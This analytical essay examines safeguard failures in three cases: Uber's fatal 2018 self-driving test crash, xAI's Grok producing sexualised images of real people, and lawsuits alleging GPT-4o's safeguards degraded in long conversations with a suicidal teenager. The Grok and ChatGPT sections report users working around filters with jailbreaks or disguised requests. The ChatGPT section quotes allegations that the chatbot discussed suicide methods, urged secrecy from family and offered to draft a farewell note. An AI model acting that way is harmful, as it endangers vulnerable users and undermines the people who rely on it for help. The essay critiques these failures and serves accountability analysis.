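The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's own collision system, City Safety, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. It was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting the board's preliminary findings, said Uber did this to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report describes two separate decisions that this explanation combines. Uber suppressed braking in its own software because of false alarms. It disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which command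 to follow if both systems tried to brake. Volvo agreed that the two systems could not run at the same time.

The second safeguard was another operator in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it put more cars on the road. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denied that cost was a factor. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told the magazine that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change.

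Uber could also check on its operators through a camera facing the driver's seat in each car, but managers seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. These checks still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash.

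On the night of the crash, her personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

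People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Researchers call this loss of attention automation complacency, and have found it in aviation, shipping and air traffic control. It gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's design relied on her to react within about a second, without an alert, after hours in which she normally had nothing to do.

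### Would Volvo's brakes have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on and a driver who did nothing. It ran 20 versions, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

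These results are encouraging, but the simulation favoured Volvo's system by assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car would have been going slightly faster than that when the brakes came on. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, produced better evidence by repeating the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 of the same model year, at the same speed, and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The board seems about right in concluding that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

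The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The newer software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This would have prevented the crash. But Uber had changed several features at once, so the replay does not show which of them made the difference. It also does not show what software Uber could have used in March, when the crash happened.

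### How a technical limit led to a choice

The answers to the four questions differ between safeguards. The clearest inability was in recognizing objects, which was difficult for every self-driving system in 2018, and the NTSB expected a system under development to make errors. Some of those errors would be false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason at 45 mph endangers the people behind it. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were in automated mode, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a short delay before braking could be technically reasonable.

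The rest of the emergency design is harder to defend. Uber's fear of false alarms explains why the software waited a second before braking. It is a weaker reason for not alerting the operator during that second, and an even weaker one for not braking hard afterwards, when the software had checked the hazard and still predicted a collision. Even if the car could not have stopped in time, braking hard would have made it hit Herzberg more slowly.

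Uber had several ways to deal with the false alarms. It could have driven more slowly, kept the software on closed courses for longer, or put more effort into human supervision. Instead, because nobody could make the software's alarms reliable, it chose to suppress the braking and rely on the operators. It then halved the number of people in the car, which reduced the supervision that this arrangement depended on. The board similarly said that the danger of removing one layer of protection depends on how good the others are.

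On the day of the crash, Uber could not simply have turned on Volvo's automatic brakes, because they conflicted with its own radar. By 20 December 2018, when testing resumed, the company had moved its radar to another frequency and agreed rules with Volvo for which system had priority. This took at most nine months and required no scientific breakthrough, which suggests that Uber could have had a second automatic brake earlier if it had been willing to delay its tests. The public findings don't establish whether anyone at Uber proposed this before the crash.

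The second operator is the strongest candidate for a safeguard that Uber was unwilling to use. Uber had used one until a few months earlier and could afford to continue. Wired put operators' pay at about $20 to $24 an hour, and the division was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But it is unclear what Uber knew. The board found that the company "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", which sounds more like a mistake than a refusal. Managers believed that a trained operator under a strict rule on phone use would watch the road.

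That belief was hard to maintain after 18 violations. On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, warned the company by email that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He urged Uber to restore the second operator and cut the fleet sharply. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the email went to the head of the division, other senior executives and lawyers, so people with authority knew of both the risk and the remedy. Five days was a short time to reorganise a fleet, but Uber could have suspended its tests, as it did the day after Herzberg's death.

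Nobody attacked the system or circumvented its safeguards. Uber's software behaved as designed, and the last safeguard, a person's attention, failed on its own. Two operators whom Uber had dismissed for taking photographs on duty told Wired that they would never have done so with a colleague in the car. They have an obvious interest in saying this, but their account is the closest thing to direct evidence that a second operator would have helped.

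### One crash, two verdicts

The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, and it traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. The division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, covered the role. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement.

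The criminal case dealt with only the first of these causes. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. The file went back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that without a second employee in the car, such a crash was "not a question of if but when". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death, according to Fortune (2019).

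The two outcomes are compatible, because a prosecutor has to show that a particular person committed a crime, while the board looks for anything that could prevent the next crash. But the criminal record alone would suggest that one distracted employee caused the death, because it includes no judgment on the decisions that made her the only safeguard left.

Uber changed nearly everything the board criticised. Its cars again carried two operators, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software no longer suppressed emergency braking, kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for jaywalkers. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. This shows that slower testing was a workable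 alternative, though it doesn't prove that Uber could have dropped the suppression at 45 mph. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of the division to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

Regulators did less in response. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked the federal road safety agency to require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Pennsylvania wrote new testing guidance with the Tempe crash in mind. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other company could still test there the way Uber had.

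## Grok's sexualised images of real people: restrictions added after the outcry

The NTSB's records on Uber have no published equivalent for Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok made a flood of sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26. But xAI announced its restrictions in public and within days of the outcry, so outsiders can see what the company was able to do once it was under pressure. (xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a part of Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns the social network X.)

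### From launch to restriction

Users of X can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies there publicly. In December 2025 xAI gave all X users tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Before that, anyone who wanted a sexualised fake of a real person had to find a tool, get a photo, generate the image in private and post it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that on X a single public request replaced all these steps, often using a photo already on the platform.

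The best-known estimate of what followed is about 6,700 images an hour. The Decoder attributes it to the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh and describes the images as sexually suggestive or revealing, a category that includes more than nudes. The estimate does not show how many were made without consent, because nobody can tell that from the image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the launch. The two estimates are compatible, since at 6,700 images an hour Grok would have made about 160,000 a day and passed two million within a fortnight.

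The Center estimates that there were 23,000 images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000 and calls them all child sexual abuse material. An outside estimate can't support that much certainty, though even a much lower number would be appalling.

On 1 January Grok responded to a public complaint by posting that there had been "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing, as quoted by Kotaku. A chatbot's reply is not a statement by its developer, and it doesn't show that anyone at xAI had counted the cases. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that at about the same time, X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted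 X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews.

On the day of that deadline, xAI introduced its first restriction, limiting image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation.

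On 14 January the company went further, saying it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. The company also promised to block users from generating such images in places where doing so was illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

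### What a quick repair proves

These two weeks are a natural experiment, meaning that events changed a condition no outside researcher could have changed. xAI added a block in mid-January, and it could presumably have added one in December, because companies don't normally invent a new way of recognising undressed people in two weeks. The speed of the fix is therefore good evidence that xAI was already able to block these images.

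The evidence would be stronger still if competitors already had similar safeguards. Virginia says that most major AI developers had designed their products so that users could not make sexualised images with them. If Virginia is right, xAI was behind the custom of its own industry, which is worse than the tug owner's position in *T.J. Hooper*. But Virginia is suing xAI and has an interest in saying this. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that when 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about the images, they acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems.

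The same group of companies ran both the platform and the generator, and had the original photo, the user's request and the result before anyone else saw the image. Perez's doubts about screening AI-generated content in advance are more plausible for a platform that receives files made elsewhere.

Speed alone doesn't show that the company had been unwilling to add safeguards earlier, though. Any company can act quickly by switching something off, and the paywall of 9 January was close to that. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but didn't make the tool better at detecting misuse. Programmers also sometimes fix in an afternoon a fault that nobody had noticed for years, and it would be unfair to conclude that they had chosen to leave it there. Before calling the earlier lack of a safeguard a choice, an investigator also needs to know whether the company foresaw the risk,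 what the safeguard would have cost, and whether it worked.

The evidence of foresight is strong but indirect. xAI had marketed Grok from the beginning as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and it promoted a "spicy mode" that Virginia says it built to produce nudity. The suit also quotes Grok's published system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Whoever wrote that line had already thought about requests in which the person might be a child, although there is an innocent reason for including it, since people often call adult women girls.

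The general danger was also already known. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 20 popular websites whose only business was undressing people in photographs.

X's official risk assessments give a different impression. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Taken at face value, this looks like a mistake, because X believed its controls were adequate, although it had little basis for that belief if its assessment left out Grok.

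Perhaps nobody with authority heard a clear warning before December. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small might well miss something. But somebody also decided to keep it that small, though not necessarily whoever approved the image tools.

A national regulator had written to X by 5 January, so ignorance cannot explain xAI's conduct after that date. If Oh's hourly rate held, Grok made about 640,000 more suggestive or revealing images in the four days before the paywall. xAI may have needed those days to build a filter, but it could have switched off image editing in the meantime. The case that xAI was unwilling to prevent such images is therefore much stronger for early January than for the launch.

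As for cost, xAI has published no figures, but the January block plainly did not end the product. Grok went on making and editing images. The people with the best claim to have lost something are those who wanted a revealing picture of themselves, and they seem to be few. Among 1,526 sexualised images that Fontana and colleagues later confirmed, only 57 came from users who wrote as if they were the person shown. (Wording is a weak guide to identity, as the researchers say, and some of the 57 may have been lying.)

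The larger burden of adding the safeguard was probably that it would make Grok less appealing. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." If permissiveness attracted users, removing it meant giving up some growth, but under Hand's test that loss is unlikely to outweigh the harm to the people in the pictures. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX later put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Nobody at xAI had that number in December, and it measures legal exposure rather than harm, but it suggests that leaving the safeguard out was a bad decision even for the company.

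### What still got through

Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the restrictions worked. Between 19 February and 27 March, more than a month after the January block, they used ten accounts to collect about two million recent public conversations with Grok, sampling at random times of day. They kept the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image that they could still retrieve. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. A human annotator checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations.

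The restrictions did not end the practice, which continued throughout the five weeks and passed 6% of image conversations on the worst day. The study does not show how much they reduced it. The 3% is a share of the images Grok made and excludes refused requests, so a filter that stopped nine out of ten attempts could still leave such a figure. There is also no sample from early January, collected the same way, to compare it with. The study covers only public threads, and it leaves out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some of them perhaps because X had taken them down.

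Some of what remained is hard to block. Users often reached a sexualised image through a series of small edits, none alarming by itself, or supplied a second picture and asked Grok to combine the two. A filter that checks only the latest message will miss these. Requests for sexualised images are also hard for people to identify. When three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations by whether the user had asked for such an image, their agreement was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of about 0.73). They disagreed, for example, about whether a picture showed a real person and whether a change made it more intimate.

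Other cases are much harder to excuse as a technical limit. About 42% of the confirmed conversations contained a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body, which is what the outcry in January had been about. Requests for bikinis and other swimwear, which xAI had named in its announcement, made up only 5%, while more than half asked for some kind of sexualised outfit. xAI may have fixed the example in the headlines and neglected the rest, but without figures from before the block, it is also possible that users had changed what they asked for.

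The numbers on repeat users are more damaging. The 1,526 images came from 839 people, just nine of whom made a fifth of the total. X could have found those nine accounts without better image recognition, because they kept making such images in public. If the January paywall was still in force, they were also paying customers. Some would doubtless have come back under new names if suspended, but suspending accounts is one of the oldest safeguards a social network has, and the company says it does this.

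The limits of the January restrictions also look like choices. The company's announcement covered the Grok account on X, and Virginia alleges that people could still make sexualised images of others through the standalone app and website, where filtering was also technically possible. Similarly, a company that blocks images where they are illegal is able to block them elsewhere, so leaving them available there is a decision about law and business.

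In June 2026 *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an elected American politician, still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic. The images could have been old, so they are evidence about removal, not about the filter. X had a poor record of removing such images even before Grok could edit pictures. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported images as copyright violations instead, X removed them quickly. X evidently could delete images but gave some complaints priority over others.

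### The company's explanation

xAI's own account is that people defeated its safeguards. In November 2026 it said that those responsible had broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. X's warning to users in early January had put the responsibility in the same place.

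Some of this is true. Virginia itself says in its lawsuit that users openly traded jailbreaks, though it adds that the companies were slow to deal with them, and guides to getting round the restrictions were still circulating in June. Users are to blame for asking for these images. But they didn't need a jailbreak before the block existed. According to Vergnolle, a photo and a simple text prompt were enough in December and early January, and the company presented its block on revealing clothing as new.

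The company says its protections are designed to refuse requests for "explicit" images of minors or real people. An image of a woman in a bikini is arguably not explicit, so the statement could be accurate about nudity but leave out much of what people were complaining about.

Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Musk also said Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". The worry has some basis, since one of the images that Fontana and colleagues counted put Donald Trump in a bunny costume, which many people would call satire. But a company could protect satire of presidents without letting strangers undress private individuals, let alone children. The complaint is also unrelated to what xAI was able to do. If xAI left safeguards out because it disliked censorship, then it was unwilling on principle, which is one of the motives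 that Kagan and Scholz described.

### Investigations without findings

Almost a year later, the main regulators have not settled the question. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update on 14 October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom narrowed it that day to X's duties on illegal content. It had set aside for now the part about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. British law requires platforms to take "proportionate" measures, so any decision should have to consider what X could reasonably have done.

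Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so Ofcom's investigation may reveal little about how xAI built the model. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, asked what Grok had actually done and told MPs, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared."

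The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is asking whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission could find that X breached its reporting duty without deciding whether better safeguards were available. On 3 December, in the week that a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle still described the investigation as unfinished.

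California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop. CalMatters (2026) reports that he appreciated the company's new restrictions but found their effect unclear. In February he had announced no finding and was still asking for confirmation that the conduct had ended. He told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove that, it would go well beyond declining a safeguard.

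The lawsuits address more directly whether the lack of safeguards was a choice. Baltimore sued in March (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Private plaintiffs have also accused xAI of omitting "industry-standard guardrails". Oregon's attorney general says that the companies "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place", which is a nearly explicit allegation that they were unwilling to add them.

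But the city and the two states are suing under consumer protection law, and they argue largely that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok was. A state could win on that point by showing that the promised safeguards did not exist or did not work, without proving that anybody could have built better ones. The companies' knowledge matters more for the penalties, since Virginia wants $2,500 for each "willful violation". Both state lawsuits rely heavily on news reports. The messages that would show who approved the December launch and what warnings they had received are not yet public.

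## ChatGPT and suicidal users: a disputed claim that safeguards weaken in long conversations

xAI restricted Grok's image tools only after the outcry. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for years to steer suicidal users towards help, so the lawsuits against it raise a different question, which is why safeguards that were already running failed.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents found the conversations on his devices and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, conceded that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If nobody knew how to prevent that, OpenAI was unable to make the model safe. The Raines say it was unwilling to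 use other protections. Both could be true, because a model and the product built around it have different safeguards.

### Allegations, answers and rulings

The family's lawyers allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025) that ChatGPT discussed methods with Adam, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to help him write a farewell note. They quote the conversations at length, so there is less doubt about what ChatGPT wrote than about why. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

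OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Carrier Management (2025), it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

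Adam's history is relevant to the cause of his death, but not to whether the safeguards worked. The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was in place, but not that it kept working. In OpenAI's own example of a long conversation, ChatGPT first gives a hotline number and, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. The argument that Adam disguised his requests would make this a case of a person defeating a safeguard, and it may be true of some requests. But disguise cannot explain ChatGPT's reply in the last exchange that the lawyers quote, where Adam made his meaning plain and ChatGPT answered, "I know what you're asking."

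The known rulings are procedural, and none settles whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate or, if so, why. In February 2026 a California judge grouped similar cases together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the motion were about deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. By August a San Francisco judge had approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A federal judge separately refused to pause or dismiss a related case about a murder-suicide (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

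More suits followed in October 2026, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Their suits, like Virginia's over Grok, may therefore never settle whether better safeguards were available.

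### What a long conversation does to a model

OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, but did not explain how. Several explanations are plausible. A chatbot writes each reply by processing its standing instructions and the conversation so far, then producing a likely continuation. After several hundred messages, most of that text is the conversation itself. If the earlier replies were warm and agreeable, another agreeable reply may be a more likely continuation than a refusal. Developers also train models on examples of good behaviour, but probably few resemble the four-hundredth message of an intimate chat. If a conversation becomes too long to process whole, the text the chatbot processes can also omit an early warning.

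Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ChatGPT can draw on previous conversations, which makes it harder to keep the safeguards consistent, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). But it can also miss a danger that is visible only across several chats.

Safeguards seem to work fairly well on single blunt questions. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which McBain and his co-authors put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, which regularly refused to answer the six riskiest. The chatbots' responses varied more when a high-risk question was slightly indirect.

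The most direct comparison for GPT-4o comes from the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, who cite the document OpenAI published about its tests of the next model, GPT-5. They report that GPT-4o responded correctly in 100% of single-prompt tests on self-harm instructions, but in only 73.5% of tests that used conversations of several rounds. Some of that drop may have come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. The test conversations were also probably far shorter than those of Adam, who by the lawyers' count eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT.

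OpenAI's later figures also don't show how conversation length affects safeguards. The Decoder reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard from 77% to 91%, and that the company put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. The two tests probably weren't comparable, so the higher figure is weak evidence that long conversations are safer. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to put the same request to the same model after five, fifty and five hundred messages, and none of these figures comes from an experiment like that.

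OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is more revealing than it looks. In this post from May 2026, the company says that new updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, but no score can exceed 100%. If the 50% is a relative increase, the old rate *p* must satisfy

1.5 × *p* ≤ 100%, so *p* ≤ 67%.

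Before the updates, then, the system failed at least a third of these tests, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. OpenAI had designed the tests to be difficult, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. But the system was still failing this many roughly a year after Adam's death, when OpenAI faced many lawsuits and had every reason to fix the problem. That is good evidence that OpenAI did not have a reliable remedy inside the model in April 2025.

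### The choices around the model

The Raines' case for unwillingness rests largely on four decisions, and the documents support some of them much better than others.

The first is the testing of GPT-4o. Edelson PC alleges that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. Statements by OpenAI staff support the claim that the work was rushed, and one employee said, "We basically failed at the process." But the team that called its testing "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, and more weeks of single-prompt tests would not have exposed a weakness in long conversations. OpenAI also had eleven months to look for one between the launch and Adam's death. The lack of long-conversation tests was probably more important than the lost weeks.

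OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should behave changed between 2022 and 2025. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the model should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the content the model must never produce to the risky situations that call for extra care.

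The lawyers read this as OpenAI lifting a ban on any discussion of suicide to keep people talking. The 2022 rule was narrower than that. It covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a supportive conversation does neither. OpenAI also says it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond with empathy and withhold self-harm instructions, so the new rule may partly have described an existing practice. There is also a humane reason for the change, since a flat "I can't answer that" is a bad reply to someone who has just confided that they want to die. The texts prove that OpenAI chose to keep such conversations going, but not that it did so to increase engagement.

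The change of rules doesn't explain the worst replies either, because the February version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the quotations are accurate, the model broke the rule in force. OpenAI chose a policy that depended on the model distinguishing support from encouragement over thousands of messages, and the model couldn't do that reliably. Relying on the model in this way made a second safeguard more important, as relying on an operator's attention did for Uber.

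The evidence about engagement is weaker. GPT-4o remembered personal details by default and had a warm, human-like manner. The lawyers say these features fostered dependence, and Adam's use did rise from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. But we can't separate the effect of the design from that of his worsening condition by looking at one person's history. The Decoder mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI says holding people's attention isn't its goal. The leaked paper makes that harder to believe, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up a safeguard to gain attention. The lawyers also cite the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI released it after Adam's death.

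The last allegation is that nobody acted on warnings. Edelson PC writes that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age, but the system never ended a conversation.

The lawyers say that the system analysed every message in real time, but they attribute at least one of the scores to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran old messages through it for the lawsuit, the results show what OpenAI could have detected, not what information it had at the time. The tool also wrongly gave Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of 0%. A safeguard that judged each item alone would have missed this one, the most urgent, but a safeguard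 that took account of the previous months might have caught it.

### What OpenAI could have done about the flags

The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds. Refusing one request is different from ending a conversation. In an example the lawyers quote, ChatGPT declined to make an image of a public figure and immediately offered other help. Recognising a request for the text of a book is also easier than judging whether a sad teenager is in danger.

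But software can interrupt a chat whatever the model writes, though it is hard to decide when it should. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a week and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. A small team couldn't read all 100,000 of those chats, but software could automatically send each person the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which people can call or text. Pausing the chat only after repeated high-confidence flags would affect fewer people. Adam had 23 such flags, which is not reason enough to set the threshold at 20, but a rule based on months of flags would probably have reached him well before his death. It is unclear whether an interruption would have helped him. It might have led him to talk to his parents, or it might have driven him away from the one place where he was talking about suicide.

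OpenAI did have a procedure for human intervention when users planned to harm others. According to its August 2025 post, a small team reviewed those conversations and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect people's privacy. That was a choice made for a respectable reason, but it doesn't explain why there was no gentler step between calling the police and continuing the chat, such as alerting a contact the user had named in advance. OpenAI said it was exploring this.

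OpenAI could also have limited the length of conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft capped chats with its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, at five turns a session after long sessions had produced bizarre replies. Microsoft soon relaxed the cap, and many users would have hated one on ChatGPT. But people in the industry knew two years before Adam's death that long conversations could go wrong and that a crude safeguard existed. OpenAI could have applied a limit only to conversations with repeated signs of danger.

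### Later repairs and earlier ability

OpenAI has since added many safeguards, but a later improvement can't by itself prove that the company could have acted sooner. OpenAI may have invented the technique in the meantime, or learned something new from the incident. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, used a new method of safety training and, by OpenAI's measure, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. This shows what OpenAI could do in August, but to infer what it could have done in April, an investigator has to find out when each component of the improvement became available.

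OpenAI could have offered parental controls before the lawsuit. It introduced them within weeks of the suit, and software commonly linked children's accounts to their parents' long before ChatGPT. The controls are weak protection, though, because parents have to know about them and switch them on. Edelson PC also cites a *Washington Post* reporter who got round them in minutes.

Age prediction, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, estimates whether a user is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. It is a harder case because it needs a model trained for the purpose and will make mistakes. But if ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, OpenAI did not need to predict his age. It only needed to use that record to apply stronger protections for minors, some of which it says it already had.

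OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Such models existed before April 2025, but the system that switches between models during a chat arrived with GPT-5. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI could have built a version of that system earlier.

The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are short notes that carry signs of danger from one chat to the next. GPT-4o's memory already carried Adam's tastes and beliefs between chats, so the basic mechanism existed. Writing accurate notes about suicide risk is harder. OpenAI trained a model and consulted psychiatrists to do it, and even then the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI could have built a cruder flag earlier, but it would have made more errors about a very private matter.

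The table applies the four questions to the main safeguards as things stood in April 2025.

| Safeguard | Did a workable version exist? | Was it in place? | How did it fail? | Would a stronger one have held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to respond safely | For short chats, but not reliably for long ones | Yes | Mostly by itself; OpenAI also blames disguised requests | More often, but no reliable version was known |
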